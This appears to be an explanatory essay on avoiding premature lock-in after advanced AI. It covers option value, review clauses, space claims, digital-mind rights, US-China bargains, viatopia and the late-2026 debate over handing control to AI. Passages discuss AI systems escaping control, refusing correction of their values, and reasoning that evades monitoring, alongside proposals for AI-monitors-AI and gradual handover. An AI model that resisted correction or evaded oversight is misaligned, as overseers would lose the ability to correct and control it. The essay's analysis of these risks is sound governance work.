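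A regime could gain permanent control in stages. It might secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first term, and this chance halves with each later term, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10%, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and will almost certainly fall eventually.

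All this depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Developers can't reliably give today's AI systems a precise goal, let alone one that stays fixed for centuries. Almost every past attempt to make a regime permanent has failed, which is another reason for doubt. An older Cold Takes essay, *Weak point in "most important century"*, called lock-in a weak part of its own case because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the case in more detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. Still, even a regime that lasted a century would do enough harm to justify caution.

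### The value of being able to wait

Option value here means the extra value of being able to delay an irreversible decision until more is known. *Option value an introductory guide* takes an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year, which now sells for $200. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the firm loses the first year's sale. The option to wait is worth the difference, $173, so the firm should build now only if waiting has other costs greater than that.

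The same reasoning applies to political decisions. Suppose a government must choose between two permanent ways of dividing resources in space. The better one is worth 100 and the worse one 40, and there is a 60% chance that the government's current favourite is the better one. Choosing it now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40, or 76, on average. The government should therefore be willing to give up as much as 24 to find out for certain which is better before choosing.

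In practice it would learn gradually. The table assumes that each year of waiting halves the chance of a wrong choice and reduces the benefits by 3. The last column also assumes a 5% chance each year that a rival takes all the resources and uses them for something worthless.

| Years of waiting | Chance of a wrong choice | Value after costs | Value if a rival may act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 76 | 76 |
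| 1 | 20% | 85 | 81 |
| 2 | 10% | 88 | 79 |
| 3 | 5% | 88 | 74 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 86.5 | 68 |

Without a rival, waiting stops being worthwhile after two or three years, because the loss from another year's delay is then at least as large as the benefit of what the government would learn. With the rival, the government should wait only one year. If the chance of a seizure were above about 10% a year, it should choose immediately, as long as choosing early would stop the rival.

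In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a pre-emption game to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Standard option theory predicts that investors will delay when outcomes are extremely uncertain, but in this game each side moves early because it fears that the other will.

Waiting also has little value if the people who decide later choose badly. One argument for preventing human extinction is that people could always end civilisation later if it turned out badly. In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Oswald-Drummond objects that in the worst futures, the people or AI systems in charge would probably be unable or unwilling to do so. A reader comments that this doesn't refute option value in general. The objection still shows that any case for delay depends on who will hold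 power later.

In the example, suppose that after one year the government could learn for certain which choice is better, but a careless successor might ignore the answer and make the worse choice. Waiting is worthwhile only if there is more than a 65% chance that the successor will use what the government has learned. The safeguards against coups described in the last section therefore also protect option value. If those safeguards are failing, it may be better to set firm limits early than to leave everything open for whoever takes over.

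### Time limits and review clauses

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests several ways to keep options open. They include preventing autocracy, slowing AI, delaying large claims in space, and giving major new laws and institutions an end date, after which legislators would have to renew them. He stresses that he hasn't examined these ideas in depth and that some may be harmful.

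Putting end dates on laws and agreements is an old idea. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

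Fixed expiry dates for laws work badly when progress speeds up. If technology advanced ten times as fast as today, a law with a 20-year limit would stay in force through two centuries' worth of change at today's pace. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire once the world has done a certain amount of computation. But if that amount were 20 years' worth at today's rate, and computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the law would expire in a little over three years, perhaps before legislators had agreed on a replacement. A short calendar limit, with an earlier review if AI progress passes an agreed threshold, would be easier to manage.

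Legislators also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a renewal. If a ban on claiming asteroids lapses, companies can start making permanent claims the next day. The law should instead default to whichever rule is easier to undo later, which here means keeping the ban.

### Resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space but is vague about private ownership. The United States takes a permissive view of private mining. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, fifty nations have signed the Artemis Accords, which set principles for using the moon's resources, but Russia and China have not. Some people want to settle the question of private ownership soon. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Space travel's new frontier* calls on President Trump to renegotiate the treaty so that people and companies can own land on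 the moon and other celestial bodies.

If governments do nothing, whoever reaches space first will probably keep what they take. A Forethought podcast lists several advantages of moving first, including scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that a country can use in space without launching it from Earth. Postponing the division of space therefore requires an early agreement that nobody will take large shares in the meantime.

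MacAskill suggests that limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also add a clause to new space laws making travel or claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, because few officials expect such travel within decades. Once they expect it, they may have only a few years to negotiate.

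Small mining projects don't have to wait. Governments could license them for a fixed period and cap the amount each company may extract, without granting permanent ownership. Deciding how to divide the stars can wait much longer, because it raises questions that nobody can yet answer well, such as what share future generations or digital minds should have.

### The legal status of digital minds

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can multiply faster than people and live in more places. Early laws on AI systems could therefore affect most of the beings who ever live. Those laws could range from letting people own digital minds, as they own software today, to letting digital minds own themselves, earn money and vote.

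Both extremes would be hard to reverse. Companies that profited from owning AI systems would resist giving them rights, while digital voters could block any attempt to take their votes away. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to a million digital minds, whose number then doubled every year. They would outnumber the human voters within seven years. Giving AI systems too many rights too early could also help them escape human control.

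But governments can't postpone every question about digital minds. MacAskill expects pressure to give AI agents some of the legal rights that corporations have, because those rights would make it easier for the agents to do business. Governments could let agents sign contracts for a few years while a person or company remained liable, and keep that separate from any decision about whether an agent can own itself. The provisional protections discussed earlier also fit this approach, because it would be easier to remove an unnecessary protection later than to undo the harm from lacking a necessary one. Developers could store retired systems instead of deleting them, which would leave open what people owe those systems.

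### The rules written into AI systems

Developers already write documents that set out how their models should behave. *Carving up the future* warns that the wording of such documents, like that of treaties and company charters, could permanently shape how the world is governed. That is most likely if AI systems help to train their successors and pass the same rules on to them.

One way to avoid this is to build systems that let people correct them. But whoever can make those corrections then controls the future, so changes to the most important rules should need approval from several independent bodies. A system that puts its own moral judgement first might refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse to let people fix a mistake in its values.

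MacAskill thinks it is safer to give an AI system a good way of reasoning about ethics than a fixed list of moral conclusions. A system whose way of reasoning is slightly wrong might notice and correct the error, while one with a slightly wrong moral view would probably try to preserve it. He doubts that companies will choose the first approach, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy. Until people can check whether a system's moral reasoning is sound, developers should keep limiting its ability to revise its own values, and they should review its rules with each new generation of models.

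### Agreements that can't wait

The main argument against delay is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, as in the earlier insurance example. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse works out how much we could lose by waiting.

In his example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1 unit. Each side values extra resources less the more it has. If 1 unit is worth 0 and every tenfold increase adds 1, then 10,000 units are worth 4. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

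The table shows how the bargain changes as one side becomes more likely to win.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A side with more than about a 92% chance of winning would reject an even split. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one side will have a 90% chance of winning, and neither knows which side it will be. Waiting that year would shrink the gains from a deal from 9,800 units to 6,016. Moorhouse shows that, on his assumptions, waiting never raises the expected gains, whatever the starting odds.

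The case for an even split depends on these assumptions. If both sides valued every unit equally, each would value the gamble at slightly more than 5,000 units, so neither would want an even split. Moorhouse also assumes the two sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there wouldn't be enough for both.

Enforcement is an even bigger problem, because the winner would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Moorhouse suggests the two countries could grow in step, so that neither became strong enough to ignore the other. They could also build AI systems that would punish any violation, even by their own side. He isn't sure this would work but is more hopeful than not. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* warns that such treaties could require intrusive monitoring, that countries might break their promises to share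 benefits, and that AI agents might exploit loopholes.

An unbreakable agreement would also be a form of lock-in. Moorhouse considers a temporary deal, like the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years. But if both countries know the terms will expire, they may race for a stronger position before the next negotiation. It would be better to make the basic guarantees last, such as respect for each other's sovereignty and a minimum share of resources, and to review the rest regularly. The countries wouldn't have to agree now on how to use those resources.

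Private deals made too early can also go badly. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. Moorhouse suggests letting people trade away only a limited part of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and letting courts or trusted AI systems cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made.

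### How to sort decisions

A decision is worth postponing if it would be hard to reverse, people are likely to learn something that could change it, and nobody else can make it for them in the meantime. The last condition fails if a delay can't be enforced.

A lasting decision should be made early if waiting would let one side make it alone, or if the sides can agree only while nobody knows who will win. The early commitment should cover only what can't wait.

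A decision should be **provisional** if people need a rule soon but don't know which one is right. The rule should include a review date and a fallback that is easy to reverse.

| Decision | Timing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns other star systems | Postpone | Countries first agree not to recognise any claims |
| A limit on large claims in the solar system | Now | It covers companies as well as governments |
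| Licences for small mining projects | Provisionally | They expire and don't become ownership |
| American and Chinese guarantees of sovereignty and a minimum share | Now | Both sides can detect violations early |
| Votes for digital minds | Postpone | Temporary protections apply in the meantime |
| Contracts signed by AI agents | Provisionally | A person or company remains liable |
| Rules for how AI systems behave | Provisionally | Several independent bodies must approve major changes |
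| A constitution that AI enforces and nobody can amend | Postpone | No government builds the means to enforce it alone |

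## What condition society should aim for afterwards

Postponing a decision helps only if society is in a good condition to make it later. People could survive an intelligence explosion and still have no say over what happens next, because a dictator rules them or because AI systems they can't remove run their institutions.

### Why survival is too weak a test

The journalist Kelsey Piper has imagined a future in which AI kills nobody and makes the world hundreds of times richer, yet leaves most people with little to look forward to. Richard Hanania, in *Humans Were Never in Control*, finds her essay annoying, but if survival were the only test, that future would be a complete success.

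William MacAskill makes a similar point about the long run in the essay series *Better Futures*. If very few possible futures are close to the best one, people could avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of what they could have achieved. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to reach a future worth 10. The expected value is then 8. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase it to 9, while making the future twice as good would increase it to 16.

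The example leaves out how hard each improvement would be. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill accepts that it is far less clear whether anyone can improve the long-run future, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

He also rejects the opposite approach of designing an ideal society and aiming for it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he points out that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look like places nobody should have to live. Each generation has been sure of an ideal whose mistakes were obvious to later ones. After an intelligence explosion, a government might be able to make such mistakes permanent.

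The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", meaning that governments should fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much of this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. It can't help a government decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security. A defender of Popper could reply that losing the chance to choose the future is also an urgent problem. But the government would then need a way to weigh that loss against the delayed cures.

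### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that society aim for viatopia, a state in which it is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to educating a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life. A good education is useful for almost any career, so the teenager can pursue it before choosing one.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia exactly in a footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

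Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 99% chance of surviving to reach a future worth 30 has an expected value of 29.7, which is too low to count as a viatopia. A society with an 80% chance of reaching a future worth 70 and a 20% chance of extinction does count, because its expected value is 56. A very dangerous society can therefore meet the formal definition, although MacAskill lists a very low risk of catastrophe among the features he wants. Nobody can calculate these values for a real society, so planners have to look at features they can observe.

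MacAskill starts with things that would help a society whatever its people want. Besides low risk, his list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. He adds conditions that help a society choose well:

- Many different futures remain possible.
- People have the ability and motivation to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time, and decisions help people get what they value.
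- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

He calls the list provisional, and it leaves out most of the practical questions, such as who commands the police. He has been more specific about how to live alongside AI systems. He would train them to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

Some of these conditions conflict. A constitution that is hard to overturn keeps out dictators but also preserves its mistakes. Dividing power eases this conflict if several independent groups have to agree to a change and no single group can block every change forever.

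Society should also protect disagreement. MacAskill cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, everyone is free to leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the others. If people can compare ways of life and move, the best communities should attract more members. But somebody has to enforce the right to leave, especially for children and for digital minds that a community creates and controls.

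### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places it second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its full potential.

Besides being safe, the period must be one in which nobody takes irreversible steps, people are free to argue and change their minds, and there is a fair way to turn the debate into decisions. The arrangement also has to last. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, through a catastrophe or a seizure of power, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

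A long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. Nozick's communities would be another, because they could improve through competition and migration without a shared period of debate. Forethought warns against assuming that the reflection must take a long time, since AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years. But people would still need time to understand the results and accept or reject them.

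### Objections to a long reflection

**Preventing irreversible steps may require a world authority that nobody can remove.** Someone would have to detect and stop such steps everywhere, and an organisation with that much power could keep itself in charge. Supporters can reply that it would need to forbid only a few acts, such as claiming other star systems, and that several countries could share the enforcement. Whether this is enough depends on the technology, because inspectors can watch a limited number of huge data centres but would have to watch everybody if anyone could run a dangerous project at home.

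**People may never agree.** One reader of MacAskill's essay objects that most people are unwilling or unable to productively discuss where society should go. But reflection can succeed without agreement if people learn what they most want and then trade. If one group cares about wilderness on Earth and another wants to build in space, each can get nearly everything it wants. Trade works much less well when one group considers another's way of life an atrocity, for example because it involves creating minds that suffer.

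Critics including Robin Hanson and Felix Stocker worry that someone may capture the reflection, or that it may never end. The officials who run it could decide whose arguments count and when the debate is over, and they would lose their jobs when it ended. A fixed end date would prevent endless delay, but a group that expected to be strongest on that date could wait for it. If the ban on irreversible steps stays in force whenever people disagree, a minority can extend it forever by continuing to disagree.

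One remedy would be to require a larger majority for each extension and to settle questions one at a time, starting with those whose answers are easiest to reverse. Another reader of the essay suggests that society should never give a final answer. That is reasonable for moral questions, but never using most of the resources in space would itself be a choice, and society might lose a great deal by making it.

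**Waiting harms people alive today.** Some people would die before new cures arrived, as they would during a pause in AI development. But leaving distant stars unclaimed would have almost no effect on people alive today, and reflecting needn't delay new medicines. The objection is much stronger if the medicines depend on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people in every field) and people decide not to build it until they have finished reflecting.

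### Gains large enough to share

MacAskill cites Eric Drexler, who calls the society he thinks we should aim for "Paretopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that AI could create so much wealth that most people should care far more about whether it is created than about how large their share is.

Suppose a country has a tenth of the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. The country would have 1,000 times what it has today if it cooperated and kept its share, and 10,000 times if it seized everything. If it values each tenfold increase equally, cooperation is worth 3 and a successful seizure 4. If a failed seizure leaves it no richer than today, seizure is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 75%. If AI could multiply resources only tenfold, the threshold would fall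 to 50%.

The result depends on what countries want. A government that valued every unit of resources equally would attempt a seizure even if its chance of success were only about 10%. Rivals also can't all have status, military superiority or control of a disputed territory, however rich they become. Large gains make cooperation easier, but governments still have to guarantee that nobody will use the new wealth to dominate the rest. Forethought makes the same case for an American promise to share power, since a guaranteed 80% of a huge total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

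### Powerful AI without superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that society should avoid the problem of controlling a superintelligence by not building one. He opposes systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and favours powerful tools that people direct. Under his proposal, scientists could still use AI to design drugs, but no AI system would be able to run a country.

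Not building superintelligence keeps more options open than building it, because people can change their minds later. The main difficulty is enforcement. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit on training compute has to become about 240 times as strict over five years to rule out the same capability. Keeping the limits in place could eventually require as much surveillance as the long reflection would.

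### Handing control to AI

The remaining option is a society governed by AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* distinguishes two versions. "Successionism" is the view that AI should replace people even if this kills them or overrides their interests. "Handoverism" is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests well.

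Scott Alexander finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots can collect rubbish better than people, cities will use them, and he thinks AI should likewise replace human legislators if it can do their job better.

Alexander's stronger argument is that an AI system that refused to serve any human tyrant might be safer than a person in command. He doubts that most safeguards against a coup would hold once AI has replaced the workers and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need, because an army has to take orders from someone. Defenders of freedom would also have to stop every attempt, since a dictator needs to succeed only once.

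A city can replace the robots that collect its rubbish, but people might be unable to replace an AI government that controlled the army. They would therefore need to be right about its values before they gave it power, and developers can't yet check an AI system's values reliably enough to know. Letting an AI system refuse unconstitutional orders is a much smaller step, since people would keep all their other powers and could test the system first.

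### The debate of late 2026

In the autumn, AI companies began arguing publicly about handing control over to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported that many people in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He says people share it because they think handover "is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

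In late November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei believed people should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that societies should never give up legitimacy or self-determination to get them. He said this applies "word for word" to government by AI. He also distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

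Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also opposed a handover. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying people could keep and even gain agency, but probably only if the whole industry changed course.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI made the most specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control.

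The company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier. Perplexity is easier to track than "intelligence", but two models with the same perplexity could have very different powers if one ran as a million copies with access to banks and factories. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman expects future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make them harder to monitor.

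In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that handover is undesirable but argues that opposing it is not a plan. He thinks every known alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use aligned AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require capping the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

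Amodei, Altman and Wang have all publicly rejected government by AI, but none of them has shown how people would stay in charge of systems that are better than humans at almost everything.

### A handover nobody chose

Competition could cause a handover even if every company and government opposed it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, speaking for himself, imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide what to invest in. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop intervening.

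Suppose companies run entirely by AI increase their revenue by 30% a year, while those that keep people in charge increase theirs by 20%. If the two groups start with equal revenue, the AI-run companies will have 83% of the combined total after 20 years. Each owner may have made a sensible business decision, but those who kept people in charge would end up with a small part of the economy. Ball warns that markets might then serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

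The good intentions of one employee or one company can't prevent this. A rule that certain decisions need human approval would have to bind all competitors. Countries face the same pressure from one another, so a national rule might not last without an international one. Forethought suggests that countries could agree to require human supervision of some robot work, which would delay a fully automated economy. But the supervisors have to be able to say no. An official who approves 5,000 AI decisions a day has about six seconds for each, so in practice the AI is making the decisions.

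### A checklist for observers

An observer can't measure how close society is to its best possible future, but can check whether people are still able to change course.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk of catastrophe low? | Independent testers can judge the most capable systems and stop their use | Testers can't tell whether a system is safe, but the developer uses it anyway |
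| Is power divided? | Courts, legislatures and rivals can overrule the strongest group | One company, leader or country could defeat all the others together |
| Can people take back control from AI? | Organisations regularly run essential services without their AI systems | Nobody remembers how to do the work, or shutting the AI down would cause a disaster |
| Do people make the important decisions? | Officials sometimes reject AI advice and can explain why | They approve almost everything, or lose to competitors if they don't |
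| Can outsiders see how much AI has taken over? | Companies and governments report it, and auditors check the figures | Only the developers know |
| Can people disagree and leave? | Critics can publish, organise and move elsewhere | People depend for their income on the authority they criticise |
| Do people reflect on their values? | They use AI advisers from different developers and sometimes change their minds | One developer's model shapes what most people hear |
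| Can rivals make deals and keep them? | Weaker parties receive what they were promised | Agreements break down as soon as one side pulls ahead |
| Do lasting decisions remain open? | Temporary rules come up for review, and legislators really do change some of them | Extensions are automatic, or a few owners already hold the main resources |

The fifth question is one of the easiest to act on now. Mowshowitz notes that the safety organisation Apollo Research has called for companies to report to government how much of their AI research they have automated. Similar reports could cover automation in armies, banks and ministries.

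Divided power and the ability to take back control matter most, because a society that has both can still repair failures in the other areas. Counting the good signs isn't enough, since a society could do well on seven or eight of these questions and still be unable to choose its future if one group could overrule everyone else. The direction of change also matters. If people could run the power grid without AI for a month last year but for only a day this year, they are losing control of it, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.
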